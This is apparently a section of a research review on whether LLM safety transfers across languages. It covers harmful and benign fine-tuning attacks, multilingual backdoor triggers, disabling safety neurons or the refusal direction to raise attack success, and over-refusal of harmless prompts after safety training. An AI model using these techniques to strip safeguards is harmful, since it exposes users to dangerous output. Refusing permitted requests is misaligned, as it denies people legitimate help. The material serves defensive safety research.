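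The evidence for a late stage is mixed. The answer language clearly affects refusal in some capable models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and several closed models. In small models and low-resource languages, it may mainly affect whether the model can give a usable answer. The language of the request matters in both groups, which suggests that signals at earlier stages are also weaker. The language of the source text matters little on its own.

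None of these tests can show at which layer the effect arises. An instruction to answer in Hindi is part of the prompt, so it can influence every layer. Translation experiments suggest that some models determine the exact output language only in later layers. To test these later layers directly, researchers could leave a harmful English request unchanged, switch the output language by altering only them, and measure whether the model still refuses.

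## Fine-tuning experiments: does safety gained or lost in one language carry over to others?

Researchers can also test what languages share inside a model by training it further in one language and measuring how its behaviour changes in the others. Unlike steering, which lasts for a single run, this fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers also depend on fine-tuning when they expect English safety examples to protect Hindi speakers.

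Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The gradient g lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. A small training step on English examples changes the weights by −η·g_English, where η is the step size, so the loss on Hindi examples changes by about

−η · (g_English · g_Hindi).

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, use a first-order approximation to explain when safety training transfers between languages. Suppose a toy model has two weights, with loss gradients of (2, 1) for English, (1, −1) for Hindi and (−1, 1) for Yoruba. At a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on English examples lowers the English loss by about 0.5 and the Hindi loss by about 0.1, but raises the Yoruba loss by about 0.1. If a change carries over, the two languages must depend on some of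 the same weights, though they need not share a harmfulness direction.

### Safety lost through harmful and harmless data

The first clear results showed that a loss of safety carries over between languages. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), Poppi, Yong and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B in one language weakened safety in all nine languages they tested, including Hindi and Bengali. The models could still answer exam questions in many languages. Changing only a fifth of the weights was enough to weaken safety, and the researchers conclude that models store safety information in a form that doesn't depend on language.

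A fifth of the weights is still more than a billion numbers, so this is better evidence that languages share weights than that safety depends on a small part of the model. Freezing the weights most relevant to safety did not prevent the loss, apparently because changes to other weights produced the same behaviour. Gains in safety may not spread as easily as losses, because refusal depends on several steps and fails if any one of them fails. The shared refusal direction shows a similar imbalance. Removing the English direction eliminated most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, while adding it restored only some.

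Other planted behaviour spreads less reliably between languages. In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained toxicity classifiers to give a wrong label whenever a trigger word appeared. In Gemma-7B, triggers planted in one language often worked in others, though not when planted in Hindi. They carried over much less in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly at all in Aya-Expanse-8B.

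Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 ordinary requests and answers in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, on one language at a time. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

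They then gave each model 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language of its fine-tuning data. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts. For the smallest model in each family, the results on the English prompts included:

| Harmful English prompts answered (%) | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
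| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning on harmless Hindi data weakened safety in English more than harmless English data did. For harmful prompts in Hindi, the Hindi data raised Gemma's compliance from 16.6% to 42.0% but lowered Llama's from 23.0% to 13.7%. With a gentler training setting, Llama's rate rose slightly instead, to 25.3%. The drops in Qwen's compliance with harmful prompts probably don't reflect better safety, because Qwen also complied less often with harmless prompts after fine-tuning, which suggests that training had damaged it.

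The larger models changed less in most tests, but the results for Gemma-3-4B show that testing only in English can be misleading. Fine-tuning on English data barely changed its compliance with harmful English prompts, and fine-tuning on other languages generally lowered it. After fine-tuning on Portuguese, however, the model answered four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before.

Hawkins and colleagues found that, in two thirds of cases, compliance rose by a larger factor when they trained and tested a model in another language than when they did both in English. The ratio exaggerates this difference because compliance usually started lower outside English. In Gemma-3-1B, for example, compliance rose by a larger factor in Hindi than in English (2.5 versus 2.2) but by fewer percentage points (25 versus 35).

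Changes in general ability did not explain the pattern. In some models compliance rose along with scores on a knowledge test, and in others it rose as scores fell. Translation errors may have affected the results for Irish, where reviewers judged 17% of sampled translations inaccurate, but no other language exceeded 2%. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, compliance rose more in languages with more text online, but the larger models showed no significant correlation.

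To look for an explanation in the models' internal states, the researchers also computed the harmfulness direction from English prompts before and after fine-tuning and measured how far it had moved. In five of the six models, it moved furthest after training on English, yet this training often changed compliance the least. In the Llama models, the smallest movements coincided with the largest rises in compliance. In the larger Gemma and Qwen models, small movements coincided with more refusal, and the smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent relationship.

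This may be partly because the measure ignores the direction of the movement. If the original vector is (4, 0), adding (2, 0) strengthens the harm signal and adding (−2, 0) weakens it, but both count as a movement of 2. The researchers also reduced the movements to two dimensions before measuring them, which may have discarded the part that affects refusal. Their results suggest that the size of a change in internal states is not a reliable way to judge whether a fine-tuned model is still safe.

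Developers who adapt a model to a new language can also weaken its safety, even when all the fine-tuning data is harmless. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists this as one risk of fine-tuning on new or even artificial languages.

### Safety neurons shared with English

If languages rely on some of the same parts of a model for refusal, training those parts might improve all the languages together. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for such parts in the attention components of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call each row or column of an attention matrix a neuron, and score its importance by how much the model's output changes when they switch it off:

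importance = average of |output with the neuron − output without it|.

Each language's list starts with the top 3% of neurons in every layer on harmful requests and excludes those also in the top 3% on harmless ones. More than 90% were in both groups, so fewer than 0.3% of neurons remained. A language's "shared safety neurons" are those on its list that are also on the English list.

Switching off a language's safety neurons made Qwen and Llama give harmful answers to more prompts. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated prompts, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) rose from 15.6% to 41.5% in Qwen and from 30.2% to 67.0% in Llama. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than 2 percentage points. Switching off only the safety neurons shared with English had a smaller effect, raising the rate outside English from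 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal in other languages relies heavily on a core set of neurons shared with English. Judging by the figures, the shared neurons matter, but much of the effect comes from neurons outside that set. The model tended to be less safe in languages with fewer shared neurons, but this could be because it knows those languages less well.

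The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the parameters, on 802 harmful English requests with refusals, together with translations of both. They compared this with training the same neurons on English data alone, and with training an equal number of random neurons on all the languages:

| Attack success (%) | Before | Safety neurons, English data only | Random neurons, all languages | Safety neurons, all languages |
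|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8 | 42.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 |

The method worked best in every row, but the reason varied by model. In Llama, training random neurons on the multilingual data already brought most of the improvement, so the data mattered more than the choice of neurons. In Qwen, the choice of neurons mattered much more, at least on MultiJail. Training on English data alone made Llama much safer across languages, changed Qwen little, and made Gemma worse.

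A better test of transfer is to leave a language out of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, attack success rates in Llama still fell from 66–73% to 13–15% across the two benchmarks. (The paper seems to have swapped the two starting rates in one table, but the fall is large either way.) With Bengali data included, the final rates were 0.6% and 6.0%. Training in other languages therefore provided most of the protection.

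Limiting training to a few neurons also helped preserve the model's abilities. Gemma's average score on exam questions in five languages was 79.0 before training and 79.4 after the researchers trained its safety neurons. Training all its weights instead lowered the score to 12.9, well below the 25 expected from random guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The paper's LoRA results are less reliable because they include identical safety figures for Gemma and Llama.

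### From neurons to pathways

Miao and colleagues extended this approach from single neurons to connections between them, and looked in the feed-forward components instead of attention. These are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They started with neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones, and paired those in neighbouring layers. They kept a pair in either of two cases:

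- The two neurons were active together on harmful requests more consistently than on harmless ones.
- Setting the earlier neuron to its average activity on harmless requests changed the later one more than a similar change to random neurons did.

The researchers built "shared safety pathways" from the pairs that appeared in both English and another language. When they set the neurons on these pathways to their average values on harmless inputs, the attack success rate outside English rose from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to random pathways of the same size had almost no effect. Oddly, disabling all the safety pathways, including those not shared with English, raised Qwen's rate less, to 82.7%, so the size of the rise is not a simple measure of how much refusal depends on each set.

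The researchers again trained only the English pathways on multilingual data, and compared the result with two other ways of training on the same kind of data:

| Attack success on MultiJail (%) | Before | Random pathways | LoRA | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that which parts of a model are trained matters more than how many parameters change. The Qwen results support this well, but the evidence from Llama and Gemma is weaker. In Llama, training random pathways gave 85% of the improvement. LoRA did as well as training the safety pathways in Gemma, and nearly as well in Llama.

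Safety gains again carried over to languages left out of fine-tuning. When each of five languages was left out in turn, the success rate of MultiJail attacks on Gemma in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average. The rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali and from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali.

Training on English data alone lowered Gemma's rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9% here, but raised the same model's rate in the neuron study. The two studies trained different components, which may explain the disagreement. Qwen's rate was 23.4% after English-only training, but the paper gives the starting rate as 15.2% in one table and 28.1% in another, so it is unclear whether training helped. Given these mixed results, English refusal training can't be assumed to protect other languages.

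The researchers' explanation of transfer depends on the gradients of the two languages agreeing, as in the toy example. They tested this indirectly by comparing how strongly each neuron distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in English and in the other language. These patterns matched better on shared pathways than on random ones. But neurons can respond similarly in two languages even when the gradients of their weights differ, so this result only partly supports the explanation.

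The two studies found safety neurons in different components, and a model can probably rely on both. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched the feed-forward components of three vision-language models in ten languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Japanese. They found a similar, moderate overlap between languages, and training the neurons from one setting partly improved safety in others. In Qwen3-VL-8B, switching off safety neurons raised attack success from 19.6% to 58.4% on requests where the harm came mainly from the text. Switching them off had the same effect on a multilingual maths test as switching off random neurons.

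### Training on templates in 44 languages

The neuron and pathway studies used translations of a fairly small set of English requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* generates much more varied data. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled slots, such as one for an illegal substance, and translates the remaining template. It then fills the slots with harmful terms, harmless terms, or the names of groups and events from the relevant culture. Because the template is harmless, the translating model rarely refuses it.

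The researchers fine-tuned several models on refusals of the harmful versions, helpful answers to the harmless ones, and a larger amount of general instruction data. They followed this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The training data covered 44 languages, and the test covered another 16 as well. The test prompts came from a separate collection of English requests. The average attack success rates outside English were:

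| Attack success (%) | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 new languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

This is the broadest evidence that safety gains carry over to new languages. Some of those languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But attack success also fell sharply in Basque, which has no known relatives, from 13.7% to 1.7% in Apertus and from 29.2% to 1.5% in Llama. It fell less in Hausa, from 11.1% to 6.9% in Apertus and from 8.7% to 3.6% in Llama.

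Including a language in the training data didn't guarantee an improvement either. Amharic was included, but the attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% for Olmo, while it fell from 31.8% to 1.3% for Apertus. Olmo's low starting rate may reflect failed answers rather than refusals.

Training also reduced attack success on prompts adapted to local cultures. In the new languages, the rate fell from 13.7% to 0.1% in Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% in Llama. Before any of this training, the adapted prompts succeeded less often than plain translations in five of seven leading open models. However, the two versions exposed different weaknesses, since fewer than half of the behaviours elicited by at least one version were elicited by both.

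The training and test prompts also came from the same template process, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its style. Results on MultiJail, an outside test, suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The average attack success rate against Llama in languages other than English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%, and in the group with the least training text (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) it fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

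Those starting rates are about a tenth of the roughly 30% that the neuron and pathway studies found for the same model and benchmark. The studies used different models to judge the answers and had only some languages in common. Within each study, the change after training is more informative than the rate itself.

### The cost of safety by language

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and this cost can differ by language. *How I Aligned Your Model* measures it with harmless versions of the test templates:

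| Harmless prompts refused (%) | English, before | English, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 19.8 |

Olmo would seem no worse if tested only in English, but in other languages it refused seven times as many harmless prompts as before. The refusal rate for these prompts had reached 28.4% after the first stage of training, and DPO then lowered it. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. When they disagreed, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful.

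The models also lost some general ability. Llama's score on a test of maths word problems fell from 84.0 to 68.5, and Apertus's from 63.3 to 51.4. On a general knowledge test, Llama lost 8 points and Apertus lost none.

The pathway study found little extra refusal of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The refusal rate fell slightly in Gemma and Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. The study didn't break these rates down by language, so a pattern like Olmo's could have gone unnoticed.

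A model can also become less useful without refusing. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four released models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, with modified versions whose refusal direction they had removed. They gave both versions harmless but harmful-sounding requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. A language's "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the modified version won.

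Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, especially in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. In many of these languages, it also protected users less. Even in Chinese, where it prevented about as many harmful answers as in English, most of the models lost more helpfulness. On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of the difference. The safety-trained models answered, but often with fewer practical details or less complete coverage.

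Qwen3-32B was the exception, with a cost of 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese and 44 to 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower cost outside English to the model's safeguards often failing to activate, since they also prevented fewer harmful answers there. A low cost can therefore indicate weak protection.

To check that removing the refusal direction hadn't produced these results, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from its base model. They trained both on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, adding 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and 40 to 44% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

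This suggests that English-only safety training changes a model's answers most in English. The version with safety training also saw fewer examples in other languages, but that should have made its answers in those languages worse, so it can't explain why that version lost fewer comparisons there than in English. Because the judge could declare a tie, losing 40% of comparisons doesn't by itself show which version was more helpful overall.

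### No equivalent test for prompt injection

All these experiments concern how models treat harmful requests. None trains a model to ignore planted instructions in one language and then tests it in another. The English and Bangla injection detector was trained on both languages, so its results don't show whether training in one carries over to the other.

The refusal results are only a rough guide to what such an experiment would find. A model trained to ignore English commands in web pages might learn to check where an instruction comes from, which should help with a Hindi page, or it might just learn English phrases typical of attacks, which wouldn't. Training could also make it ignore legitimate Hindi instructions from its user, much as Olmo began to refuse harmless requests outside English. The test would therefore need to present the same Hindi instructions in two places, in the user's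 message and inside a web page. It would also need a comparison model trained on an equal amount of ordinary English data, because Hawkins and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in other languages.
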